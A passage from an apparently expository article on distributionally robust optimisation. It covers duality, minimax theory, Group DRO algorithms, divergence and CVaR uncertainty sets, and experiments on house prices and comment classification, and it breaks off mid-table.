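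No finite list of linear inequalities describes a ball. Conic duality handles such sets by generalising the condition $Aq\le b$, which means that $b-Aq$ lies in the cone of vectors without negative entries. A cone is a set that contains every non-negative multiple of each of its points, and a conic programme allows another closed convex cone $\mathcal{K}$ in place of this one. The multipliers $\lambda$ must then satisfy $\lambda^\top s\ge0$ for every $s$ in $\mathcal{K}$, and the derivation above uses only this property of them. The maximum is guaranteed to equal the smallest bound if some allowed $q$ puts $b-Aq$ in the interior of $\mathcal{K}$, a premise that the linear case did not need. Without such a $q$, a gap can remain between the maximum and the smallest bound.

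For a ball of radius $r$ around weights $p$, small enough to contain no negative weights, the answer has a closed form:

$$\max_{\|q-p\|_2\le r,\;\mathbf{1}^\top q=1} q^\top L=p^\top L+r\,\|L-\bar L\mathbf{1}\|_2,$$

where $\bar L$ is the plain average of the losses. With equal weights on the three hospitals and $r=0.1$, the worst case is 0.583, at shares of 40.7%, 32.7% and 26.6%. Every share moves a little, whereas the worst vertex of the triangle leaves out the hospital with loss 0.2 altogether.

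Duality also covers distributions over infinitely many outcomes. Scarf's set fixes the mean and variance, so the multipliers are the coefficients of a quadratic function of $z$, and the dual constraint requires this quadratic to lie on or above the loss everywhere. The quadratic's expectation depends only on the mean and variance, so it is an upper bound on the expected loss under every distribution in the set. For example, suppose the mean is 0, the variance is 1 and the loss is $\max(z,0)$. The quadratic $(z+1)^2/4$ is never below the loss and has expectation 1/2. It touches the loss at $z=-1$ and $z=1$. The distribution that puts probability 1/2 on each of these points has the right mean and variance and an expected loss of 1/2, so it attains the bound and is a worst case.

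Curved sets can make the final problem harder to solve. Kuhn and colleagues point out that, for sets defined by means and covariances, the dual is often a semidefinite programme, in which the unknowns include matrices that cannot have negative eigenvalues. This happens even when the loss consists of linear pieces and the outcomes lie in an ellipsoid, where one might hope for an easier problem with quadratic constraints. Chen and colleagues describe a similar difficulty for sets with a transport budget, where the single minimisation is convex but its many extra variables and conic constraints can make it too slow to solve even at moderate sizes.

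### The minimax theorem and the least favourable mixture

DRO chooses the model first and then finds the worst mixture for it. With the order reversed, the model can be fitted to a known mixture, which can only lower the loss:

$$\max_q\min_\theta\; q^\top L(\theta)\;\le\;\min_\theta\max_q\; q^\top L(\theta).$$

The minimax theorem gives conditions under which the two sides are equal. Its simplest form requires that the models $\theta$ and the mixtures $q$ each range over a convex, compact set (closed and bounded, when there are finitely many parameters), and that the objective be continuous, convex in $\theta$ and concave in $q$. The objective here is linear in $q$, and therefore concave. *StablePCA* (2025), which looks for directions that summarise data from several sources, relies on this form of the theorem. Model parameters are often unbounded, so Chen and colleagues require only that,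 for at least one distribution in the set, the models whose expected loss is below any given level form a compact set.

Mixture convexity is needed for the two sides to be equal, even though, by the hull theorem, adding mixtures never changes the worst-case risk. Suppose the set in the two-group example contains only the two pure groups. Someone who knows the group in advance can predict its target exactly, so the left side is 0, while the right side is 0.25. Allowing all mixtures raises the left side to 0.25 and leaves the right side unchanged.

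When the two sides are equal and both optima are attained, there is a saddle point $(\theta^*,q^*)$, which satisfies

$$q^\top L(\theta^*)\;\le\;q^{*\top}L(\theta^*)\;\le\;q^{*\top}L(\theta)\qquad\text{for all allowed }q\text{ and }\theta.$$

The left inequality means that $q^*$ is a worst case for the robust model $\theta^*$, and the right one means that $\theta^*$ minimises the expected loss under $q^*$. ERM would therefore produce the robust model if it had unlimited training data from $q^*$, which is called the least favourable mixture. In the two-group example with shares from 5% to 30%, the lowest attainable loss, $q(1-q)$, is largest at 30%, and ordinary training on that mixture gives the robust prediction, $\theta=0.3$.

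A worst-case mixture for the robust model need not be least favourable. If all shares are allowed, the robust prediction $\theta=0.5$ has the same loss on every mixture, so each pure group is a worst case for it. But training on a pure group gives $\theta=0$ or $\theta=1$, and only training on the equal mixture gives $\theta=0.5$.

Chen and colleagues find the same difference under a transport budget. For a fixed decision, some worst-case distribution has at most $N+1$ points. A least favourable distribution may need up to $N+n+1$ points, where $n$ is the number of decision variables (or $KN$ if that is smaller, for a loss made of $K$ concave pieces). They prove this bound can't be improved in general. So even if a solver returns a worst-case distribution for the robust decision, ordinary training on that distribution may not recover the decision.

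### Robust training as reweighted training

If the robust model is the ERM solution for some mixture, a modeller might simply reweight the training data and skip DRO. Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, examine how far this equivalence goes. They allow for calibration constants $r_k$, which are subtracted from the losses so that a group that is hard for every model doesn't dominate:

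$$\min_\theta\max_k\;\{L_k(\theta)-r_k\}.$$

Setting every $r_k$ to 0 gives Group DRO. Setting each to the lowest loss attainable in that group gives minimax regret.

For finitely many distributions with differentiable expected losses, they prove that every local minimum of this problem is a stationary point of the expected loss for some mixture, meaning that the gradient of that loss is zero there. The proof is short and does not require convex losses. Suppose the convex hull of the gradients of all the $L_k$ at the local minimum did not contain the origin. Then a hyperplane would separate the hull from the origin, and a small step in the corresponding direction would lower all the losses at once, which is impossible at a local minimum of their maximum. The origin is therefore a weighted average of the gradients, and the weights define the mixture.

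An infinite family must also be tight, meaning that for any $\varepsilon>0$, a single bounded region holds at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the probability under every member. The proof also assumes that the gradients are bounded and change smoothly. Without tightness, there may be no such mixture. Słowik and Bottou give the example of all normal distributions with variance 1, whose mixtures can spread ever more widely along the line without approaching any distribution. Images have bounded pixel values, so families of image distributions are always tight.

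They also prove the converse: if $\theta^*$ is a local minimum of the expected loss for some mixture, it is also a local minimum of the calibrated problem with $r_k=L_k(\theta^*)$. In the two-group example, the ERM prediction of 0.1 is the calibrated DRO solution with constants of 0.01 for the large group and 0.81 for the small one. Ordinary training is thus equivalent to DRO that allows a much higher loss on the small group.

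When the losses are convex, stationary points are global minima, and calibrated DRO and reweighted training are exactly equivalent. DRO is still useful, because the right weights depend on the loss, the class of models and the calibration constants, and nobody knows those weights before solving the problem. Słowik and Bottou are more critical, concluding that DRO moves the difficulty to specifying the problem. Someone still has to decide which losses are acceptable for which groups, and no supposedly unbiased dataset settles this. That seems right, though a bound on the group shares is often easier to defend than a list of training weights.

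ERM on the least favourable mixture may also fail to return the robust model. Suppose two groups have losses $\theta$ and $-\theta$, with $\theta$ between −1 and 1. The robust choice is $\theta=0$, and the least favourable mixture weights the groups equally. Every $\theta$ has an expected loss of 0 on that mixture, so ERM could return 1 or −1 instead. This problem doesn't arise if the minimiser under the least favourable mixture is unique, as it is in the squared-error example.

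### What changes when losses are not convex

The losses of neural networks are not convex in their parameters, and a stationary point need not be a minimum. Słowik and Bottou give an example with one parameter and two groups:

$$L_1(\theta)=\tanh(1+\theta)+\varepsilon\theta^2,\qquad L_2(\theta)=\tanh(1-\theta)+\varepsilon\theta^2,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is small and positive. The larger of the two losses is lowest at $\theta=0$, where both are about 0.76. This is a stationary point of the equal mixture, as the theorem requires, but for that mixture it is a local maximum. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, ERM on the equal mixture moves to about 2.75 or −2.75, where the average loss is only 0.10. One group's loss is then −0.87 and the other's is 1.07, which is well above the 0.76 of the robust solution. No other mixture gives a better result for someone trying to recover that solution, because both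 losses curve downwards at 0 and so does every weighted average of them. The minimax equality fails too, since $\max_q\min_\theta$ is 0.10 and $\min_\theta\max_q$ is 0.76.

An algorithm that raises the weight of the worse-off group fails to stop at 0 here. Starting from the minimum that favours group 1, it shifts weight to group 2. The first minimum remains for a while and then disappears, and the model jumps to the minimum that favours group 2.

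It is less clear how much this matters for large networks. Where all the group losses curve upwards, every mixture of them does too, so a stationary point there is a local minimum. Słowik and Bottou think that large networks often end up at such points, because studies of how these networks train find that the loss around them is mostly flat, with upward curvature in a few directions, but they say that a firm conclusion needs more evidence. If a large network can also reach almost zero loss on every training example, all the $L_k$ are close to zero together, and DRO and reweighting have little left to influence. Which of the many near-perfect solutions training selects, and hence how the model does on new data, then depends on regularisation, such as penalties on large parameters.

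### Vertices, inequalities and linear maximisation

A polytope can have few inequalities and many vertices, or the reverse. The box $-1\le\delta_i\le1$ in 20 dimensions has 40 facets, one for each inequality, and $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$ vertices. The cross-polytope, defined by $\sum_i|\delta_i|\le1$, has 40 vertices and 1,048,576 facets. In three dimensions these are the cube and the octahedron. The table compares four convex sets with 20 coordinates, and its last column gives the maximum of a linear function $c^\top x$ over each set.

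| Set | Facets | Vertices | Largest value of $c^\top x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box, each coordinate from −1 to 1 | 40 | 1,048,576 | Sum of the $\lvert c_i\rvert$ |
| Cross-polytope, absolute values summing to at most 1 | 1,048,576 | 40 | Largest $\lvert c_i\rvert$ |
| Shares of 20 groups, none above 10% | 40 | 184,756 | Average of the ten largest $c_i$ |
| Ball of radius 1 | none | infinitely many | Length of $c$ |

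The size of the single minimisation depends on how the set is described. Listing the vertices $v_1,\dots,v_M$ gives one constraint $\nu\ge v_j^\top L(\theta)$ per vertex, so the capped shares would need 184,756 constraints. The inequality form needs only 20 constraints and 21 non-trivial dual variables, apart from the sign conditions on $\lambda$. If a set has too many facets, extra variables can sometimes reduce the number of inequalities. For example, writing $\delta=u-v$ with $u,v\ge0$ and $\sum_i(u_i+v_i)\le1$ describes the 20-dimensional cross-polytope with 41 inequalities.

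Neither count measures how hard it is to find the worst case. For each set in the table, maximising a linear function takes at most a sort or a sum, even though three of the four have too many vertices to list easily. To find the worst shares for a given model, one ranks the 20 groups by loss and gives 10% to each of the ten with the highest losses. For many algorithms, having such a fast routine matters more than the number of vertices.

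The cutting-plane method, for example, keeps a short list of vertices, trains the model against that list, and then calls the routine to find the worst vertex for the trained model. If the loss at that vertex exceeds the largest loss on the list by more than a tolerance, the method adds the vertex and trains again. Kuhn and colleagues report that the theoretical bound on the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of decision variables, but that in practice a few rounds often bring the solution close to the optimum. Retraining a large model from scratch in every round would still take a lot of compute.

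### Alternating steps on the model and the weights

Machine-learning implementations more often update the model and the weights together. Each round starts with a gradient step on the model, using the current weights:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\sum_k q_{t,k}\nabla L_k(\theta_t).$$

If the parameters are restricted to a set, the algorithm then projects $\theta_{t+1}$ onto it, which means moving to the nearest allowed point. The weights move the other way, towards the distributions with high losses. When every mixture is allowed, the usual choice is a multiplicative step,

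$$q_{t+1,k}=\frac{q_{t,k}\,e^{\gamma L_k(\theta_t)}}{\sum_j q_{t,j}\,e^{\gamma L_j(\theta_t)}},$$

which keeps the weights positive and their sum at 1. With $\gamma=1$ and losses of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, equal weights become 46%, 31% and 23%. For other convex sets, the algorithm can take the step $q_t+\gamma L(\theta_t)$ and project the result onto the set. After $T$ rounds it returns the averages $\bar\theta$ and $\bar q$ of all the values visited. Averaging is important because the individual values may circle the saddle point without approaching it, as they do for the two losses $\theta$ and $-\theta$.

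The proof that this works shows where convexity enters. Bai, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries*, set it out for Group DRO. Write $\phi(\theta,q)=q^\top L(\theta)$ and measure the error of the result by

$$\max_q\phi(\bar\theta,q)-\min_\theta\phi(\theta,\bar q),$$

which is zero exactly at a saddle point. Because $\phi$ is convex in $\theta$ and linear in $q$, this error is at most

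$$\frac1T\Big[\sum_t\phi(\theta_t,q_t)-\min_\theta\sum_t\phi(\theta,q_t)\Big]+\frac1T\Big[\max_q\sum_t\phi(\theta_t,q)-\sum_t\phi(\theta_t,q_t)\Big].$$

Each bracket compares a sequence of choices with the best single choice in hindsight. Online learning theory also calls this difference regret, but it is not the regret of the earlier sections. For bounded sets and gradients, suitable step sizes keep both brackets below a multiple of $\sqrt T$, so the error falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$. Reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, so halving the error takes about four times as many. If every round uses all the group losses, the bound on the weights grows with the number of groups $m$ only as $\sqrt{\log m}$, which is a good reason to use multiplicative steps when there are many groups.

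The algorithm estimates losses and gradients from samples. Earlier methods drew either one sample from every group in each round or a single sample from one group. Bai and colleagues allow any number $r$ between 1 and $m$, which may change from round to round, for example because human annotators have varying amounts of time. One sample comes from a group drawn according to the current weights, and the others come from groups chosen at random from the rest. For fixed $r$, the error after $t$ rounds is of order $\sqrt{m\log m/(rt)}$. Reaching error $\varepsilon$ therefore takes about $m\log m/\varepsilon^2$ samples in total for every $r$, which is close to the best possible, and a larger $r$ reduces only the number of rounds. Their method can also stop at any time, without a number of rounds fixed in advance, and it removes a factor of $\log t$ from the previous bound for methods with that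 property.

Projection can be the slow step. Giang-Tran and Shafiee (2026), in *Projection-Free Algorithms for Nonsmooth Stochastic Convex-Concave Saddle-Point Problems*, replace projection onto the original set with a linear maximisation routine, for the model, the weights or both. The algorithm still projects onto a simple enclosing set, such as a ball or a box, but this takes little computation. They prove that the number of rounds remains of order $1/\varepsilon^2$, even for losses with kinks and gradients estimated from samples, and that no method of this type can do better in general. An earlier paper by the same two researchers and Ho-Nguyen, *Projection-Free Algorithms for Minimax Problems* (2026), also covered losses that are not convex in the model. In the smooth convex case, its general rate was $1/\varepsilon^6$ when both the model and the weights avoided projection. At that rate,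 cutting the error tenfold takes a million times as many rounds, compared with a hundred times as many at $1/\varepsilon^2$.

Giang-Tran and Shafiee also tested their algorithms on a robust classification problem in which the model is a matrix with a limit on its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. Projection onto this set needs a full singular value decomposition, whereas linear maximisation needs only the leading singular vectors. The versions that avoided projection for the model made faster progress in computing time. For the weights, which ranged over all mixtures of the data points, the two kinds of step took about the same amount of computation, and with sampled gradients the version that kept projection there did especially well, so linear maximisation helps mainly where projection is slow.

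For smooth losses and exact gradients, the Mirror Prox method is faster. It takes a trial step, computes the gradients there, and uses them to take the real step from the original position, which damps the circling. *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss* (2025) uses it for a variant of Group DRO and obtains an error of order $1/T$, compared with $1/\sqrt T$ for the single-step method.

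Chen and colleagues apply the alternating idea to sets with a transport budget, where a direct step on the distribution would involve infinitely many variables. In each round they compute the worst-case distribution for the current decision by dividing the budget among the data points, then take a gradient step on the decision. The method needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, and in their experiments it was much faster than solving the single minimisation with standard solvers.

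For neural networks, the weight step is unchanged, but the error bound above no longer holds, because averaging several networks' parameters can produce a much worse model than any of them. The guarantees are then weaker. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025), for example, proves that its alternating algorithm returns an approximately stationary point, where the worst-case risk may be far above the lowest attainable.

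### When the worst shift is hard to find

All these methods need to find the worst case for a fixed model, or at least to reliably improve on the current candidate for it. A convex set of mixture weights is enough for this, but a convex set $\Delta$ of other shift parameters $\delta$ may not be, because the expected loss need not be concave in $\delta$.

In a standard example from Duchi, the quadratic constraint $\|A\theta+B\delta\|_2^2\le1$ must hold for every $\delta$ in a box. The left side is convex in $\theta$ for each $\delta$, so its maximum over the box is also convex in $\theta$. But checking the constraint for a single $\theta$ requires maximising a convex quadratic in $\delta$ over the box, which is NP-hard even to approximate.

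A problem about networks explains the difficulty. Suppose that one wants to divide the nodes of a network into two camps so that as many links as possible run between the camps. Let $\delta_i$ be 1 or −1 according to the camp of node $i$. The number of links between camps is then

$$\sum_{\text{links }(i,j)}\frac{(\delta_i-\delta_j)^2}{4},$$

a convex quadratic in $\delta$. Its maximum over the whole box $-1\le\delta_i\le1$ is attained at a vertex, so maximising it over the box also solves the original problem. This problem, known as maximum cut, is NP-hard. The convexity of the quadratic guarantees a solution at a vertex but gives no hint as to which one. With 20 coordinates a computer can try all 1,048,576 vertices, but with 60 there are more than $10^{18}$.

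Such quadratics arise even in simple DRO problems, such as when a linear model predicts several quantities with squared error and a shift adds the same vector $\delta$ to every input. The expected loss is then a convex quadratic in $\delta$, and finding the worst shift in a box includes maximum cut as a special case. The problem is easy if the model predicts only one quantity, because the loss then depends on $\delta$ only through the change in the prediction, $\theta^\top\delta$, and it is enough to check the largest and smallest values of that change.

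Even among convex sets, the difficulty of maximising $\|B\delta\|_2^2$ also depends on the set's shape. The problem is hard over a box, but over a ball of radius $r$ the maximum is $r^2$ times the largest eigenvalue of $B^\top B$, which standard routines compute quickly.

Replacing the set of shifts with its convex hull doesn't make the worst case easier to compute, because maximising a linear function over the hull still requires finding the worst single shift.

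## Shifts that reweight the training data

If a hospital begins to treat more elderly patients, its data may contain the same kinds of patient as before but in different proportions. A density ratio $w(z)$ describes such a shift. On a sample of $n$ points, it replaces the equal weights $1/n$ with $q_i=w(z_i)/n$. These weights are never negative and add up to 1, so they lie in the simplex, the polytope whose $n$ vertices each put all the weight on one point. The worst case over the whole simplex is the largest loss in the sample, so modellers use smaller convex sets around the equal weights.

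### Trimming, contamination and total variation

A trimming set caps every weight at $1/(\alpha n)$. The worst case gives this maximum weight to the points with the highest losses until the total reaches 1. The worst-case risk is therefore CVaR, the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the data. Writing $\ell_i$ for the loss on point $i$, duality gives

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min_\eta\Big\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^n\max(\ell_i-\eta,0)\Big\}.$$

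The best $\eta$ is the threshold that separates the worst fraction $\alpha$ of losses from the rest. If the loss is convex in $\theta$, solving a single convex problem gives both the threshold and the model.

Huber contamination mixes the training distribution $P$ with an arbitrary distribution $R$, so that $Q=(1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon R$. In the worst case, $R$ puts all its probability on the point with the highest loss, so the worst-case risk is $1-\varepsilon$ times the mean loss plus $\varepsilon$ times the largest loss. If $R$ may use only the training points, the set contains every weighting that gives each point at least $(1-\varepsilon)/n$, whereas trimming sets an upper limit on each weight.

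A total variation ball allows at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the probability to change places. The worst case takes this probability from the points with the lowest losses and adds it to the point with the highest. Its risk is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-\varepsilon}+\varepsilon\,\ell_{\max}.$$

*Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Berrett and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula from the other two by combining the removal of low-loss data with the addition of arbitrary data. The ball contains both the contamination set with the same $\varepsilon$ and the trimming set with $\alpha=1-\varepsilon$.

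Suppose a model has losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8 on five equally weighted data points, no other points can occur, and $\varepsilon=0.4$. The mean loss is 0.40. Contamination leaves a weight of 0.12 on each of the first four points and raises the last to 0.52, for a worst-case mean loss of 0.56. Trimming to the worst 60% puts a weight of one third on each of the last three points, which gives 0.567. Total variation moves the weight of the first two points to the last, so the weights become 0, 0, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, which gives 0.66.

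Contamination and trimming give almost the same number here, but they differ in large samples. With a million points, trimming to the worst 60% gives each point at most about 1.7 millionths of the weight, while contamination can still put 40% on a single point.

### Divergence balls

An $f$-divergence measures how far the density ratio is from 1 by $D_f(Q\|P)=\mathbb{E}_P[f(w(Z))]$, where $f$ is convex and $f(1)=0$. For a ball of radius $\rho$, Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, start from the known dual

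$$\min_{\lambda\ge0,\,\eta}\;\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\lambda f^*\Big(\frac{\ell-\eta}{\lambda}\Big)\Big]+\lambda\rho+\eta,\qquad f^*(s)=\sup_t\{st-f(t)\}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence has $f(t)=t\log t-t+1$, for which $f^*(s)=e^s-1$. Setting the derivative with respect to $\eta$ to zero gives $\eta=\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\ell/\lambda}]$. The expectation in the dual then vanishes, which leaves

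$$\min_{\lambda>0}\;\lambda\rho+\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\ell/\lambda}].$$

The worst-case weights are proportional to $e^{\ell_i/\lambda}$, so they rise smoothly with the loss. Every point keeps some weight unless the ball is large enough for all the weight to go to the points with the highest loss.

In the five-point example, the smallest KL ball that contains the whole trimming set has radius $\log(1/\alpha)=\log(5/3)\approx0.511$. Its worst case is 0.663, with weights of about 3%, 5%, 7%, 26% and 59%. This is much higher than the trimming set's worst case, because the ball also contains distributions that concentrate on a single point.

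| Set on $n$ points | Condition on the weights | Worst-case risk | Shape for the five points | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | $q_i\ge\frac{1-\varepsilon}{n}$ | $(1-\varepsilon)\bar\ell+\varepsilon\,\ell_{\max}$ | Polytope, 5 vertices | 0.56 |
| Trimming | $q_i\le\frac{1}{\alpha n}$ | $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$ | Polytope, 10 vertices | 0.567 |
| Total variation | $\frac12\sum_i\lvert q_i-\frac1n\rvert\le\varepsilon$ | $(1-\varepsilon)\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-\varepsilon}+\varepsilon\,\ell_{\max}$ | Polytope, 30 vertices | 0.66 |
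| KL ball | $\sum_i q_i\log(nq_i)\le\rho$ | $\min_{\lambda>0}\lambda\rho+\lambda\log\frac1n\sum_i e^{\ell_i/\lambda}$ | Curved | 0.663 |

Total variation is also an $f$-divergence, with $f(t)=|t-1|/2$, and it gives a polytope because this $f$ is piecewise linear. The chi-squared divergence, with $f(t)=(t-1)^2/2$, gives a round ball cut off by the faces of the simplex. As long as no weight reaches zero, its worst case is the mean loss plus $\sqrt{2\rho}$ standard deviations. The smallest chi-squared ball that contains the trimming set in the example has a worst case of 0.613.

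KL and chi-squared belong to the Cressie–Read family, in which $f(t)$ grows like $t^k$ for large $t$ when $k>1$. Chi-squared has $k=2$ and KL is the limit $k=1$. For $k>1$, Duchi and Namkoong reduce the dual to

$$\min_\eta\;c\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_P\big[\max(\ell-\eta,0)^{k_*}\big]\Big)^{1/k_*}+\eta,\qquad k_*=\frac{k}{k-1},$$

where $c=(1+k(k-1)\rho)^{1/k}$. Only losses above the threshold $\eta$ count, and the power $k_*$ determines how much the largest of them dominate. CVaR corresponds to $k=\infty$, where $k_*=1$. When $k$ is smaller, a ball of the same radius is larger and the worst case depends more heavily on extreme losses. With KL, the worst case is finite only if $\mathbb{E}_P[e^{t\ell}]$ is finite for some positive $t$, which fails for many heavy-tailed losses.

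Smaller values of $k$ also require more data. Duchi and Namkoong prove that the model trained on $n$ samples has a worst-case risk within about $n^{-1/\max(k_*,2)}$ of the best attainable, and that no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. For $k\ge2$ the rate is the usual $1/\sqrt n$. For $k=1.25$ it is $n^{-1/5}$, so halving the error takes about 32 times as much data instead of four times as much.

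### Subgroups that nobody has recorded

The trimming set contains exactly the distributions of possible subgroups that make up a share of at least $\alpha$ of the training population. If a subgroup with distribution $Q$ has share $a\ge\alpha$, then $P=aQ+(1-a)Q'$, where $Q'$ is the distribution of everyone else. The density ratio of $Q$ to $P$ therefore can't exceed $1/a$, which is at most $1/\alpha$. Conversely, if the density ratio never exceeds $1/\alpha$, then subtracting $\alpha Q$ from $P$ leaves no negative probabilities, so $Q$ describes a possible subgroup of share $\alpha$. CVaR is thus an upper bound on the expected loss of every subgroup with a share of at least $\alpha$.

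This matters when group labels are missing. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) gives the example of lenders in the United States, who generally may not ask applicants for their race. A lender can't train on the worst racial group without knowing who belongs to it, but can still limit the model's loss on every group above a chosen size.

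The bound can be loose. In the five-point example, a subgroup with losses 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8 has a mean loss of 0.5, while the CVaR is 0.567. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, point out that the model with the lowest CVaR may not have the lowest loss on the worst of the groups that actually exist. The trimming set also contains subgroups that no one would recognise as groups, such as the people whose answers happened to be noisy.

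### Restricting what the weights may depend on

Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong's marginal DRO removes these noise-defined subgroups by letting the density ratio depend only on the input $x$, not on the answer $y$. The worst-case risk is then the CVaR of $\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid X]$, the average loss among cases with the same input. Averaging within inputs evens out the noise, so this risk is never higher than the worst-case risk when the density ratio depends on both $x$ and $y$.

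They illustrate the difference with a line through the origin, $\hat y=\theta x$, and absolute error. In 85% of cases, $x$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and $y$ is $x$ plus standard normal noise. In the other 15%, $x$ is uniform between −1 and 0 and $y=|x|$ exactly. The line $\theta=1$ fits the majority as well as the noise allows, with an average loss of 0.80, and has an average loss of 1 on the minority. If the weights may depend on both $x$ and $y$, the worst 15% has an average loss of about 1.89, and roughly three quarters of it is majority cases with large noise. If the weights may depend only on $x$, the worst 15% has an average loss of about 1.16 and is mainly minority cases, where a different line would help.

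Most data sets contain only one answer per input, so the average loss at that input is unknown. Duchi and colleagues assume that this average varies smoothly with $x$, and their method in effect shares losses between nearby points before averaging the tail. With complete sharing it reduces to ERM, and with none it reduces to weights that depend on $x$ and $y$. The method needs about $n^2$ extra variables, and its guaranteed convergence slows as the number of input variables grows. In their simulation with 50 input variables, however, it outperformed ERM and ordinary DRO once there were more than about 1,000 samples.

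On real data, their results favour the restriction. They trained models to predict people's similarity ratings for pairs of words. On roughly the hardest 5% of pairs, ERM did little better than chance, ordinary DRO nearly halved the error, and marginal DRO reduced it further. On COMPAS, a data set for predicting whether offenders will reoffend, they split the test data in seven ways, by age, race, sex and type of offence, and measured the error on the group with the higher error in each split. ERM's errors were between 37.5% and 44.6%. Trimming on $x$ and $y$ together raised them by 1.2 to 7.4 percentage points. The better version of marginal DRO lowered six of them by 1.1 to 2.6 points and left the seventh about the same. These gains are small, but the comparison is fairly strong evidence that noise in the answers caused the trouble with ordinary trimming.

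Marginal DRO assumes that the labels for a given input have the same distribution in every subgroup. Duchi and colleagues note that this is reasonable when people label the data by looking at the input. The assumption is doubtful when predicting reoffending, which may depend on income or location even among people with the same recorded features. Duchi and colleagues therefore extend the method to allow for unmeasured variables, provided the modeller can bound how much these variables change the average loss at each input.

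A modeller can shrink the set further by choosing a few attributes $Z$, such as age and region, and letting the weights depend only on them. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) uses such sets to test finished models rather than train new ones. It estimates the average loss for each value of $Z$ and takes the CVaR of the estimates, with a correction for estimation error. The modeller can also state an acceptable loss and find the smallest $\alpha$ for which the worst case stays below it. All subgroups larger than this then have an acceptable average loss. This result is easier to explain to a regulator than the radius of a KL ball, and it covers combinations of attributes that nobody thought to check.

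The 2021 conference version of the paper applied the test to models that predict doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, for 4,788 patients. On the worst 5% of patients, every model had about six times its average error. The paper also tested four models that classify land use from satellite images, using images from 2002–2013 to predict which would do best later. The model with the lowest worst-subgroup loss on those images did not have the lowest average loss, but it was the most accurate on images from 2016–2018, at 56% against 51–53% for the others. Its accuracy in Africa was 38%, against 31–33%. The test favoured this model without using any later data, though the comparison covered only four models on one data set.

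### Contamination when losses have no upper limit

If $R$ can be any distribution, not just one on the training points, the contamination set includes data that have never occurred before, but the largest loss in the formula may be infinite. For example, a linear model with squared error can have an arbitrarily large loss when the answers are unbounded. The worst-case risk is then infinite for every model and every positive $\varepsilon$, so it cannot be used to choose between models. Total variation balls have the same problem because their formula also contains the largest loss.

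Chen, Berrett and colleagues confine the contamination to a bulk set, a bounded region that holds most of the training distribution. They fit a mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ to one part of the data and give each of the $m$ remaining points the score $\|\Sigma^{-1/2}(z-\mu)\|$, its distance from the centre relative to the spread of the data. The bulk set is the ellipsoid of points with scores up to a threshold. To make it hold at least $1-\gamma$ of the training distribution with confidence $1-\delta$, they choose the smallest threshold that covers a fraction

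$$1-\gamma+\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

of the $m$ scores. The square root allows for sampling error. With $\gamma=\delta=0.05$, this fraction exceeds 1 unless $m$ is at least 738, so the method doesn't suit small data sets.

The robust objective applies the contamination formula within the bulk set, giving $(1-\varepsilon)$ times the mean loss plus $\varepsilon$ times the largest loss in the ellipsoid. For a linear function of the data, $a^\top z+b$, the largest value in the ellipsoid is $a^\top\mu+b+t\,\|\Sigma^{1/2}a\|$, where $t$ is the threshold. Many common losses are piecewise linear in the data, and training with them becomes a linear or second-order cone programme.

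Data outside the bulk set need a separate bound. Chen, Berrett and colleagues prove that, for non-negative losses and a suitable $\varepsilon$, the expected loss at deployment is at most the robust objective plus a term for the tail. In one version, this term is the root-mean-square loss at deployment multiplied by the square root of a bound on the share of data outside the bulk. If that bound is 5%, the term is about 22% of the root-mean-square loss. The modeller can't compute the guarantee from training data alone, because it depends on the true level of contamination and the size of losses at deployment.

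The first of three tests of the bulk method is a newsvendor problem with five items, where each unsold unit costs 3 and each unit short costs 8. The training demand is heavy-tailed, and 0%, 10% or 20% of the test data come from sudden surges. The comparison covered several KL methods and a Wasserstein method designed to resist outliers. For demand this heavy-tailed, the KL worst case under the true distribution is infinite, and KL methods return finite answers only because they use finite samples. With surges, the bulk method had the lowest average of mean cost and standard deviation. Without surges, its best setting was about as good as the best alternatives, but large values of $\varepsilon$ made it too cautious. It took 1.3 seconds in total, compared with 1.7 to 3.6 seconds for the KL methods and 23.5 for the Wasserstein method, partly because it needed fewer samples.

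The second test predicts Californian house prices. The researchers trained linear models on the eastern half of the data, tested them on the western 20%, and left out the data in between. The bulk set combined an ellipsoid for the features with a separate interval for prices, because a single ellipsoid would have fixed the relation between features and prices to the one found in the east. The table gives the errors in tens of thousands of dollars.

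| Method | Mean absolute error | Mean error on the worst 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination in the bulk set | 10.7 | 23.9 |
| Wasserstein DRO | 12.3 | 26.5 |
| ERM | 12.7 | 27.7 |
| CVaR | 13.0 | 27.2 |
| Ridge regression | 13.2 | 27.7 |

The bulk method was clearly best, and its cross-validation took 1.3 seconds, compared with more than 5 for the other two DRO methods. But the bulk method also replaced the training sample with a smooth distribution fitted to it, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the uncertainty set. CVaR reduced the tail error only slightly relative to ERM and increased the mean error.

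The third test uses CivilComments, a WILDS data set of online comments with 16 groups defined by the identity mentioned and the correct label. Here the bulk method adds contamination to the mixtures of known groups used in Group DRO. All methods trained a linear classifier on the same simple word features.

| Method | Mean accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
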